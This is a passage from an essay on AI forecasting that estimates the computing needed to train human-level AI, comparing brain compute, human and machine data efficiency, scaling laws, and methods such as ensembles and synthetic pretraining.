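| Raven | 2e22 |
| GPT-3 | 3e23 |
| Human | 1e25 |

From this he predicted that AI would become about as capable as people between 2026 and 2032. The ordering of animals is hard to dispute, but where programs belong in it is much less clear. Cannell put VPT, a program that learned to make diamond tools in the game *Minecraft*, somewhere between a cat and a raven. But VPT learned largely by imitating recordings of human players, which no cat could do, and it lacks most of a cat's abilities.

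*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* puts GPT-4's training at about 2e25 FLOP. That is twice Cannell's total for a human, yet GPT-4 was well short of human-level AGI. Cannell expects hardware to reach the brain's level first and software to catch up afterwards. Given that delay, the model can help estimate when AGI becomes affordable, but not how much computing a particular algorithm needs.

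Cannell's human total is also about 160 times the 6e22 FLOP in the lifetime calculation. He later gave a lower figure in the comments under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, estimating that training the brain's language areas takes 1e22 FLOP, compared with 3e23 for GPT-3. If those areas are a tenth of the cortex, as Byrnes assumes, training the whole cortex takes 1e23 FLOP. That is close to Byrnes's own figure, and would take an RTX 4090 about 38 years.

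They disagree about memory, which is why Cannell thinks training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs. By his figures, a GPU has to use each byte it reads about 1,000 times to run at full speed, and a single brain-like learner can't reuse data that much because it has nothing to batch. He would therefore train about 1,000 copies at once, all sharing what they learn. Storing each copy's own recent experience would take many more GPUs than the arithmetic alone.

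He estimates that such a cluster could get through a human lifetime of experience in about a month. This assumes that 1,000 copies learning side by side gain nearly as much as one learner living 1,000 times as long. His cluster has a hundredth as many processors as OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a gaming card isn't enough for the training, but many companies could afford it.

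### Why is training so expensive compared with running?

A person learns and later works with the same brain, so raising a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computing as one year of the engineer's work. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes contrasts this with a claim by Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, that training an AI would take several hundred million times as much computing as running it for a year. Byrnes believes Karnofsky extrapolated that ratio from language models, but says he has no great explanation for the difference.

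Dividing the rule of thumb for a language model's training compute by the one for its running compute shows where most of it comes from. The number of parameters cancels out, and 6 ÷ 2 leaves 3:

ratio = 3 × training tokens ÷ tokens processed in a year of work

At ten tokens a second, a model working around the clock gets through about 3e8 tokens a year. That gives these ratios:

| Learner | Training data | Training compute ÷ one year of running |
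|---|---|---|
| Person | 20 years of experience | 20 |
| GPT-3 | 3e11 tokens | 2,900 |
| Model with 100 times GPT-3's data | 3e13 tokens | 290,000 |
| Ratio of 300 million, in line with Karnofsky | 3e16 tokens | 300,000,000 |

GPT-3's ratio is about 140 times a person's, and Karnofsky's is 100,000 times GPT-3's. To reach his figure, a developer would need 100,000 times as much training text as GPT-3 had, or another kind of training that uses as much computing. Karnofsky was describing a future human-level system, and larger models usually train on more data, so his ratio isn't absurd. At 1e15 FLOP/s, his ratio implies about 1e31 FLOP of training, a tenth of Cotra's short-horizon anchor.

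The ratio also depends on how developers train and use a model. A model that writes 100 tokens a second instead of 10 does ten times as much computing in a year, which cuts the ratio to a tenth. Training a smaller model on more text, to reduce the computing needed to run it, raises the ratio.

A ratio of 20 assumes that an AGI could learn from about as much experience as a person gets. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI forecasting, has suggested that people's ratio is so low because the brain is oversized for its short training. The ratio determines how far Byrnes's claim about running an AGI also applies to training one. If one card can run an AGI at human speed and the ratio is 20, the same card can train one in about 20 years. Training would take 2,900 years at GPT-3's ratio.

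### Does the estimate leave out evolution?

Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution shaped how the brain learns, so a newborn's brain isn't a random network. The lifetime calculation counts none of that process. If an AGI developer had to repeat all of it, Cotra estimates the computation would take 1e41 FLOP, which is more than 1e18 times the lifetime figure and more than any computer could perform.

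But most of that computing had no lasting effect on anyone's brain, because animals don't pass on what they learn through their genes. Natural selection acts on which animals survive and reproduce, and everything it has contributed to the brain's design has to fit in the genome, which is tiny compared with a trained network. A developer can also deliberately test a design, measure what went wrong and change it, while evolution depended on random mutations.

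Developers would still have to find a good design, and that takes experiments. Byrnes expects one or two full-length training runs to be enough, along with many smaller ones. He cites GPT-3, which he believes OpenAI trained in a single full run after choosing the settings from smaller tests. But OpenAI already had a working design to enlarge, and someone looking for an unknown algorithm might need far more attempts. A thousand full-lifetime runs at 6e22 FLOP each would take 6e25 FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimate for Mythos 5. A large company could afford that search, but it would take one RTX 4090 24,000 years.

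The objection is strongest if the genome specifies many details that a learner needs and that are hard to discover by experiment. Cannell argues against this, noting that human brains have the same main parts as those of other mammals. He thinks evolution had too little time to invent a major new part after our ancestors split from other apes. In his view, humans mostly got a larger primate brain and a longer childhood.

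That is a good reason to think the step from ape to human was simple, but it is weak evidence about how hard it was to evolve the mammal brain, which took far longer. Once someone has found a design that works, though, later developers can copy it and need computing power only for training, just as each child inherits a genome without repeating the evolution that produced it.

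## How much less data do people need than machines?

A few gaming cards could train an AGI in about a year only if it learned from roughly as much experience as a person gets. Today's models need far more data than people to reach a given level of skill. How much more they need depends on what you count as data. In one common comparison, a model gets a million times more data than a person, but in another, a child gets 15 times more than the model.

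The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, makes the case for a very large gap. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to:

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

Patel says the strongest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, or between 50,000 and a million times as much as a person. Developers of large open-weight models report training on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which is 70,000 to 190,000 times a person's figure. A token is slightly less than a word, but the difference hardly matters at this scale. If anything, Patel's number for people is too high. Recordings of children under four suggest that they hear a few million adult words a year, which would add up to only tens of millions by age 12.

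People also learn practical skills from much less experience than machines do. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, or about 330 million hours at 30 miles an hour. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of robot demonstrations, and Patel says this still isn't enough for complex, open-ended jobs.

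To teach a model an office skill, developers hire at least hundreds of experts to write example answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. They even hire specialists in turning old documents into tidy Word files. The model then attempts each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

AlphaStar, the program that plays *StarCraft II*, is an older example. It began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, about 18 years of play. Twelve training systems then ran for 44 days and together generated roughly 13,300 years of new play. A person can become competitive at the game in well under a year.

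### Do the senses make up the difference?

Children also learn from what they see. In slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and 16,000 waking hours, which gives 1.15 million gigabytes. The model's 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, come to 20,000 gigabytes.

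Several of these inputs need correcting. Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea-pig retinas in 2006 and estimated from the results that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through a million fibres. That is 10 bits per fibre, not 10 bytes. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the second one might add only 20%. On the other side, training collections have grown since LeCun's estimate, but text is very predictable, and each token carries perhaps 4 bits of real information instead of the 16 it takes up in storage. Here are both versions of the sum for a 12-year-old:

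| | LeCun's inputs | Corrected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Visual data per second | 1.6e8 bits | 1.2e7 bits |
| Waking seconds by age 12 | 2e8 | 2e8 |
| Total visual data | 3.2e16 bits | 2.4e15 bits |
| Training text | 1e13 tokens × 16 bits = 1.6e14 bits | 4e13 tokens × 4 bits = 1.6e14 bits |
| Visual data ÷ text | 200 | 15 |

Even in the corrected sum, the child gets 15 times more data than the model. But the sum counts everything that leaves the retina, and most of what a child sees at any moment is the same as a moment earlier. Unlike the text figure, the visual figure mostly doesn't allow for this predictability. Patel estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory data in total by adulthood, or between 25 and several hundred tokens per waking second. At 100 billion tokens, a person still gets 100 to 2,000 times less data than a frontier model. Many frontier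 models also train on images and video, which the table leaves out.

People who are born blind are better evidence than either calculation. Byrnes recalls, but says he didn't check, that vision makes up more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain. If so, a blind child receives less than 2.4e13 bits by age 12, under a sixth of the information in the training text. Yet blind people are generally as intelligent as everyone else, except at tasks that directly require sight. Byrnes says the same of deafblind people. In other estimates, hearing, touch and balance make up a much larger share of the data, perhaps as much as vision. If those estimates are right, blind children still receive a great deal of data.

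Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in fewer words than Patel's 200 million, because they have to look at the signer or the page. Many deaf children still become fluent signers. Patel cites no study for his claims about blind and deaf people. Their experience shows that human-level intelligence doesn't require an enormous amount of visual data, but because their other senses still work, it doesn't show that a machine could do without senses.

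### What could evolution have put in the genome?

On another view, people seem to learn from little data only because most of the learning happened during hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Training a language model from scratch would then correspond to evolution and childhood combined.

The genome is far too small to carry anything like a trained network. It has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, which takes 2 bits:

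3e9 letters × 2 bits = 6e9 bits = 0.75 GB

Patel gives 3 GB for the genome, which allows a byte per letter. Two bits per letter are enough, which brings it to 0.75 GB. The weights of Kimi K3, a frontier model, take up 1,500 GB, about 2,000 times as much. The 0.75 GB would provide only 0.00006 bits for each of the brain's 1e14 synapses. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, and only 1% to 2% of it codes for proteins.

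So the strengths of a person's synapses must come almost entirely from that person's own experience. But the genome, at 0.75 GB, could easily specify the brain's layout, its learning rule and the settings for that rule. For comparison, the code that trains a language model can fit in a few hundred lines.

It could also specify reward functions, which determine what a learner tries to achieve and avoid. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist whom Patel interviewed, argues that these were the more important product of evolution. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for approval all direct a child's attention to experiences worth learning from. Curiosity has helped machines too. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to do many things right before scoring any points, so programs that learned only from the score made almost no progress. Agent57, a DeepMind program also rewarded for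 reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on that game and on all 56 others in the usual test set, though it played for far longer than a person would need to.

A curiosity reward may take only a few lines of code. Social drives are probably harder to copy, because natural selection adjusted them to life among other people. Byrnes has written a lot about the brain's rewards, but he attributes most of the gap to a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet.

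Patel has a further reply, which I expect to trouble anyone who relies on evolution. If the trillions of tokens in pretraining replace what evolution supplied, the pretrained model should learn new skills with as little teaching as an educated adult needs. But AI developers still hire hundreds of experts for each skill they add to a model, far more teachers than a programmer needs to learn another language.

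The genome also specifies a very large brain. Large networks need less data than small ones to reach the same error, and if a synapse is comparable to a parameter, the brain is roughly 10 to 15 times larger than the rumoured size of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. But under the scaling-law formula, size can only partly make up for a lack of data, because the formula adds separate error terms for size and data, and a larger network reduces only the first.

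When developers divide their computing power between network size and data most efficiently, the error from limited size and the error from limited data are about equal. An infinitely large network would have no error from limited size, so its error from limited data could double without making the total worse. That error is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ tokens^0.3, so it doubles when the data shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. Patel concludes that size can't explain a gap of thousands or more, and that people must be on a different scaling curve.

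The formula comes from models trained on large amounts of text, and nobody knows whether it holds for a brain-sized network with a child's data. It also describes only how well a model predicts text, and a commenter on Patel's essay pointed out that a small improvement in prediction might produce a large improvement in some other skill, such as learning from a few examples. Still, if the formula is roughly right, size accounts for one of the four to six factors of ten in the data gap between people and machines.

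### How much do people know before they start?

A 16-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent about 90,000 waking hours learning how objects move, what other people are likely to do and what road signs say. Even counting all of that, Patel estimates that the teenager needs 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Tesla's 330 million hours fit that estimate, at about 3,600 times the teenager's waking hours. Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles on public roads. Driving them took about 70 times the teenager's waking hours, but the company also trains on billions of miles of simulated driving.

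In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues measured how much people rely on this kind of knowledge. They built a simple platform game with ladders, keys, spikes and monsters, and then made versions that hid what players would normally recognise:

- Plain blocks replaced meaningful objects, so that a key no longer looked like a key.
- Extra blocks distracted players from the objects that mattered.
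- Background textures hid which surfaces could hold the character and where the ladders were.
- Things that worked in the same way, such as two ladders, no longer looked alike.
- A 90-degree rotation meant that gravity no longer pulled towards the bottom of the screen.

Several of these changes were each enough to slow players down a lot. When the researchers masked the main cues about objects all at once, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2. They explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising which moves worked. On a smaller version of the game, a curiosity-driven learning program did about as well without the first three kinds of cue as with them, because it had no prior knowledge of what objects such as keys were for. Only the change that made similar things look different slowed it down.

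So familiar cues were worth a factor of ten or more in a short game, much less than the factor of thousands for driving. But the masked players still knew that objects persist when nobody is watching, that pressing a button moves something and that a game has a goal. All their prior knowledge together could be worth much more than a factor of ten.

In 2021, Tsividis and colleagues gave a program built-in concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned Atari-style games nearly as quickly as people do. The program wasn't a neural network that had learned these concepts from data, so the result is stronger evidence that the knowledge is useful than that a machine could easily acquire it.

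Byrnes accepts that comparing a person's 30 hours of driving practice with Waymo's data is unfair, but he thinks a fair comparison would also favour people. It would give a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then 30 hours in a real car. He argues that if any known algorithm could learn to drive that way, someone would have done it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla do.

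One possible answer is that the finished program wouldn't fit in a car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 GB of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has over a thousand times as many synapses, and small networks need more data. The experiment may also need more computing than anyone wants to pay for. Byrnes rejects both explanations. Nobody has tried the experiment at full scale, so his argument depends on how confident you are that a company would have tried it.

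Models also learn much that no person does. They train on text about nearly every subject, in dozens of human and programming languages. They also practise predicting the next word, which people rarely do and are bad at, and by 2022 language models were better at it than people. Byrnes's guess that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much information as a person lets us roughly adjust for this. If a hundredth of the text would be enough to learn what one person knows, the gap in words falls from a factor of 50,000 to a million down to a factor of 500 to 10,000. This adjustment is itself a guess that depends on Byrnes's, and it doesn't explain why it takes hundreds of experts to teach a model a single office skill.

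### Can models learn quickly from a prompt?

A trained model can learn some things about as fast as people do. After seeing one example of a new notation, or reading the manual for unfamiliar software once, it will often use the notation or software correctly. This is called in-context learning. The model's weights stay the same, and everything it learns this way is in the text it is working on.

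The best test of this is ARC-AGI-3, whose unfamiliar games come with no instructions. The score depends on how many actions a player takes to work out the rules and reach the goal, so the test measures data efficiency directly. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

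The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. An AI that takes ten times as many actions scores 1%, and one that takes 26% more scores 63%. When the test came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model worked out the rules of each game, wrote them down in its own shorthand and used them to plan its moves.

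That score depended on Astra keeping its reasoning from one move to the next. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% when the test software discarded its reasoning after every action and 38.3% when it kept the reasoning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In one game described in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was kept, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

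The difference hasn't gone away. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning carried over and 70.3% without. Claude Fable 5.2 did best on the standard setup, with 81.2%. If nobody saves the text when a session ends, the model loses what it learned, because its weights haven't changed. A person who has played the game once will still know how it works next week.

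There are other reasons to be careful with these scores. They count only moves in the game, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves. Newer models may also have practised on similar puzzles, since developers have known the format since 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test of this using Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Claude Opus 5 had nearly quadrupled the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, but it improved much less on Witness. It stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common mechanics, before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Nobody has published the same test for Astra.

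Even allowing for some practice, Astra's result is strong evidence that a neural network can learn from very few examples. But Astra first had to train on far more text than anyone could read, much as a teenager has 16 years of life before learning to drive in 20 hours. The case for a gaming card depends on whether a machine could reach that point with only as much experience as a person gets in total.

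### What can a model learn from a child's worth of text?

An annual research contest called BabyLM tests part of this. Entrants train language models from scratch on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers estimate that a child has encountered about 100 million words by age 13. The official collection includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles. Since 2025, a model may go through its text only about ten times.

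Models don't need much data to learn grammar. The BLiMP test checks whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair, so guessing scores 50%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models in the 2025 BabyLM contest, trained on 100 million words, did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. BabyLM (2026) added a multilingual track, and its best English score in May was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

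Understanding language is harder for the models. Every 2025 entry fell short of people on a set of tasks that includes answering questions about a passage and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Charpentier and colleagues also gave an award to a study in which models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children on conversational norms, such as staying relevant.

With 10 million words, the results are weaker still. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten of the top entries in that track, which the paper's own model was leading in September. The ten scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP. On questions about everyday physical actions, they scored 36% to 41%, where guessing gets 37.5%. They also did badly at tracking where an object was after someone had moved it, which a child learns by watching.

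Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test the models by giving them instructions and examples in the prompt, but found that models trained on so little text couldn't use them reliably. They cite earlier work in which the circuits needed for learning from a prompt formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is at least ten times as many words as a person encounters by adulthood, so the quick learning in ARC-AGI-3 seems to depend on far more data than any child gets.

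BabyLM models lack a child's senses and are very small. One of the strongest in 2025 had about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training it took about 1.2e18 FLOP, or four hours on an RTX 4090. Byrnes's upper bound for a human childhood is 6e22 FLOP, about 50,000 times as much. The contest therefore shows what current methods can do with the amount of text a child gets and very little computing, but not what they could do with that text if they used as much computing as a brain.

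### How the comparisons differ

| Comparison | Person | Machine | Ratio | What is unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words by adulthood | 210 million | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | Machine gets 50,000 to 1 million times more | Leaves out the senses; the model learns far more subjects and languages |
| Sight by age 12 against training text | 2.4e15 bits | 1.6e14 bits | Child gets 15 times more | Counts repeated scenes as new data; blind people manage without it |
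| Driving, practice only | 20 hours | 330 million hours (Tesla) | Machine gets 16 million times more | Ignores 16 years of experience; the company may not train on every mile |
| Driving, with earlier life | 90,000 hours | 330 million hours (Tesla) | Machine gets about 3,600 times more | Treats every waking hour as driving practice; the car's network is small |
| *StarCraft II* | Under a year | 13,300 years | Machine gets over 13,000 times more | The person already understands games; AlphaStar reached a higher level than most players |
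| New office skill | A few teachers | Hundreds of experts | Roughly 100 times more teachers | Nobody has counted the examples; every copy of the model gets the skill |
| Child-sized text | About 100 million words by 13 | 100 million words, read up to ten times | Equal by design | The model is tiny and has no senses |
| Unfamiliar games | Median first-time player | GPT-6 Astra | Machine needs fewer actions on 96% of levels | Leaves out training data and thinking time; the model may have practised on similar games |

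## Would a more data-efficient learner need less computing?

The simplest argument for cheap training uses the rule that training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts today's frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. Training one of them on 30 trillion tokens takes:

6 × 5e12 × 3e13 = 9e26 FLOP

A person manages with about 200 million words. If the same model could learn as much from 2e8 tokens, training it would take:

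6 × 5e12 × 2e8 = 6e21 FLOP

An RTX 4090 could do that in 2.3 years at its full 32-bit rate, but the model wouldn't fit in its memory. The 5 trillion parameters would take up 2,500 GB at 4 bits each, which would fill 105 such cards, and training would need extra memory. A model with 10 billion parameters would need only 40 hours of arithmetic for the same text. But smaller networks need more data to reach a given error, so training on that extra data would offset some of the reduction in arithmetic.

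The argument also assumes that a data-efficient learner does no more work on each token than today's models do. It might instead need little data because it works hard on what it gets, by rereading each passage, practising on variations of it or imagining what else could have happened. If it does k times as much computing per token, then:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens × k

| k | Training compute for 2e8 tokens | Time on one RTX 4090 |
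|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6e21 FLOP | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 6e22 FLOP | 23 years |
| 1,000 | 6e24 FLOP | 2,300 years |
| 150,000 | 9e26 FLOP | 340,000 years |

At k = 150,000 the saving is gone, and the learner costs as much to train as today's models.

The brain gives some idea of how large k has to be. Byrnes's upper bound for 20 years of brain activity is 6e22 FLOP, which matches the row for k = 10. That total covers everything the brain does, including sleeping, daydreaming and going over old memories. If his bound is right, people don't get their data efficiency from enormous amounts of reworking. With Carlsmith's figure of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain, k would be about 100.

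### Can a larger network make up for less data?

Larger networks learn more from each token, but Patel puts the most that extra size can save at about a factor of ten. That limit follows from the Chinchilla law, which researchers at DeepMind fitted to their language models in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error when it predicts text, N is its number of parameters and D is its number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tried three ways of counting the parameters and got nearly the same constants each time. The best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

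With a fixed amount of training compute, N × D is fixed, so a developer can only trade parameters against tokens. At the best mix, making the model slightly larger and cutting the data by the same percentage leaves the error unchanged. This happens when:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size error is then β/α times the data error, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data error. An infinitely large model has no size error, so its data error can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the total gets worse. Since the data error is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of:

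(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The original constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, give 8.5. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, estimated α at 0.3478 and β at 0.3658, which give 7.1.

An infinitely large model would take infinite computing to train, and the cost climbs steeply well before that. With the replication's constants, a developer who starts from the best mix and wants the same error from less data has to pay this much:

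| Data cut by a factor of | Model grows by a factor of | Training compute grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 450 | 75 |
| 7.1 | Infinity | Infinity |

The best mix of model size and data is the one that reaches a given error with the least computing, so under this law, enlarging the model beyond that mix to save data always takes more computing.

The derivation assumes that model size and data contribute to the error separately. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which the two interact, and this law mostly predicts runs outside the fitted range better than the Chinchilla form. The true limit could therefore be higher or lower than 7 to 9, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to explain the gap between people and machines.

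### Is the brain an oversized network?

Some people think size explains much of the gap anyway. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman said that by the Chinchilla law, a human-sized brain should ideally get many millions of years of education. Animals don't live that long. An animal with a 50% chance of dying every three months has about one chance in a thousand of surviving for 30 months, so it would rarely live to benefit from a long childhood, however much it learned. A developer, by contrast, can train a model for ten times as long by paying roughly ten times as much.

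This explanation doesn't imply that AGI needs more computing than a brain. If the brain is too large for the amount of experience it gets, a smaller network with the same learning method and far more experience could reach the same ability with less computing. But a developer training on only a lifetime of experience would need a very large network, which would be hard to fit in 24 GB of memory.

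Byrnes discussed Shulman's argument in a note he added to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* in June 2023. He thinks there is probably some truth in it but is sceptical that it is most of the explanation, for three reasons:

- He doesn't think the brain's memory capacity is nearly large enough.
- The argument seems to fit poorly with the way people's skills level off, since an undertrained learner should keep improving with practice. He adds that other effects of age make this evidence hard to interpret.
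- He thinks the cortex learns so differently from a Transformer that the Chinchilla law probably doesn't apply to it, even roughly.

His point about capacity looks weaker since 2024, when he corrected himself and accepted that learners need far more capacity than they fill with knowledge. His doubt about applying the law to brains is stronger. A commenter in *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big* shares that doubt, and also doubts that anyone can convert neurons and lifetimes into parameters and tokens to within a factor of ten. Shulman's own figure shows how much the conversion matters. At 20 tokens per parameter, a brain with 1e14 synapses should get 2e15 tokens. A person would need 170 million years to hear and read that many words, but only 360,000 years if the senses supply 100 billion tokens by adulthood.

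Even if the law does apply, size isn't enough to make up for so few words. An infinitely large network trained on 200 million tokens would predict text about as well as an ordinary one trained on 1.4 to 1.7 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ordinary network would have around 80 million parameters, fewer than the smallest version of GPT-2 from 2019. An infinitely large network trained on 100 billion tokens would match an ordinary one with about 40 billion parameters, roughly comparable to a language model from 2022. The oversized-brain explanation is therefore much more plausible if children learn mainly from what they see and do than if they learn mainly from words.

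### Spending computing to save text

AI developers have reason to make their models more data-efficient, because each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while the compute they use for pretraining grows fourfold. Researchers have therefore started to test how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text when computing is plentiful.

The easiest way to get more from a fixed supply of text is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that, for up to about four passes, repeated text works nearly as well as new text. This saves data but no computing, because the model still processes the same number of tokens. The benefit of further passes drops quickly, and eventually the model memorises its text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Larger models reach that point after fewer passes, according to *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026). With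 a standard training recipe, a fixed supply of text therefore limits both the useful size of the model and the useful number of passes.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, got past this limit. They used 200 million tokens of web text, about as many words as a person meets by adulthood. To reduce memorisation they used weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero so that only the useful ones stay large. Their largest models needed it about 30 times stronger than usual. Results then kept improving as the models got larger, and the researchers estimated that an infinitely large model would do as well as the standard recipe given 2.29 times as much text.

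A model with 1.4 billion parameters already achieves most of that gain. On the fitted curve, its error is about 3.47, compared with 3.75 for the standard recipe and 3.43 for an infinitely large model. A model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would be 70,000 times larger, but would reduce the error by only about 0.04 more. This is an extrapolation, but it is further evidence that size alone doesn't explain how people learn from so few words.

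Ensembles, which are groups of models that train separately on the same text and then average their predictions, worked better. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns, so the average makes fewer mistakes. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard recipe did with 3.75 times as much text. The estimated limit, with infinitely many infinitely large models, was 5.17 times as much. Under the researchers' rule for choosing settings, each of the five models makes 16 passes over the text, so the ensemble needs 80 passes and about 1.3e20 FLOP, or 19 days on an RTX 4090.

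Later work has confirmed that ensembles use spare computing well. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found that, with 100 million tokens of training data, some earlier recipes got worse with more computing, while its own kept improving. The new recipe reduced perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, by 14% compared with them. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) found that an ensemble can beat a single wider or deeper model that uses the same amount of computing. In its analysis, the number of models should grow at least as fast as the time spent training each one.

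The largest reported gain comes from Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*. They save many models from each training run instead of training every model from scratch. The size of the training steps rises and falls every two passes through the data, and they save a copy of the model at each low point. After a warm-up, each new copy also learns from the predictions of the one before. Finally, they use a short calculation to set how much weight each copy's predictions get.

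With 1.8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens, 256 passes of this method did as well as a reference recipe with 12 times as much text. Increasing the number of passes to 960 matched the recipe with only 12.9 times as much. If the reference recipe uses a model of the same size and reads its text once, 256 passes take about 21 times as much computing as the reference run they match, and 960 passes take about 74 times as much. The method does use less computing than older ensembles, because it needed only 56 passes to match what they achieved with 256.

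These runs are a better test of human-like learning than the BabyLM contest, whose models used very little computing. The 960 passes took at least 1e21 FLOP, which is more than Byrnes's upper bound for a lifetime divided by 100 (6e20 FLOP). The 100 million tokens are about as much language as a 13-year-old has encountered. The ensemble they produced answered 49% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where guessing gets about 25%. Current methods therefore fall far short of a teenager even with that much computing and as much language as a teenager has encountered, though they also lack a teenager's senses.

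Data efficiency doesn't always require so much extra computing. Kim and colleagues further trained a pretrained Llama model on mathematical text. Updating the weights after smaller batches of text raised its average score from 30.6% to 34.5%, with the same 4 billion tokens and no extra computation. An ensemble of four models trained repeatedly on those tokens scored 40.4%, beating a single model trained on 73 billion tokens with the original settings. Four passes by each of the four models would take slightly less computation than one pass through the 73 billion, so the ensemble may also have saved training compute. Much of the improvement came from fixing poor settings, however, which developers can do only once.

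Another way to use computing is to generate new training text. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a 2025 method, finds pairs of documents on related subjects, trains a model to write one document of each pair from the other, and uses that model to produce new documents for pretraining. The new documents keep the topic but change the angle or the level of detail. Models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, trained this way on up to a trillion tokens, did better than models trained repeatedly on the original text. Their improvement in question answering was up to about 60% of what 20 times as much real text would have given. The comparison matched the number of tokens in the final training run, but didn't count the computing needed to find the pairs, train the generating model and produce its documents.

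### A saving that disappeared

In early 2026 a stranger method seemed to save both data and computing. Lee and colleagues trained a language model on cellular automata before training it on text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that changes step by step, following a rule that sets each cell's next value based on its neighbours. Each grid followed a different random rule, so the model could predict the next step only by inferring the rule from the earlier steps. The researchers hoped this skill would carry over to language.

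A model with 1.6 billion parameters that first trained on 164 million tokens of such grids reached 5.7% lower perplexity on text than one that didn't. Models trained this way also learned 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Starting with the grids helped more than starting with ten times as many tokens of ordinary web text.

The saving disappeared when *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) compared methods at equal training compute. Cellular automata, nested brackets, a made-up language of names and references, and computer code were all tested, and none beat using all the compute on ordinary text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, training on it repeatedly worked better.

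Stern and colleagues reproduced the original benefit, at 5.4%, but it depended on the model's starting weights. Different starting weights improved both methods and eliminated the difference between them. Earlier comparisons had also restarted part of the training process midway through the plain-text run, which Stern and colleagues found made that run worse. The models also gradually lost what they had learned from the grids once they began training on text.

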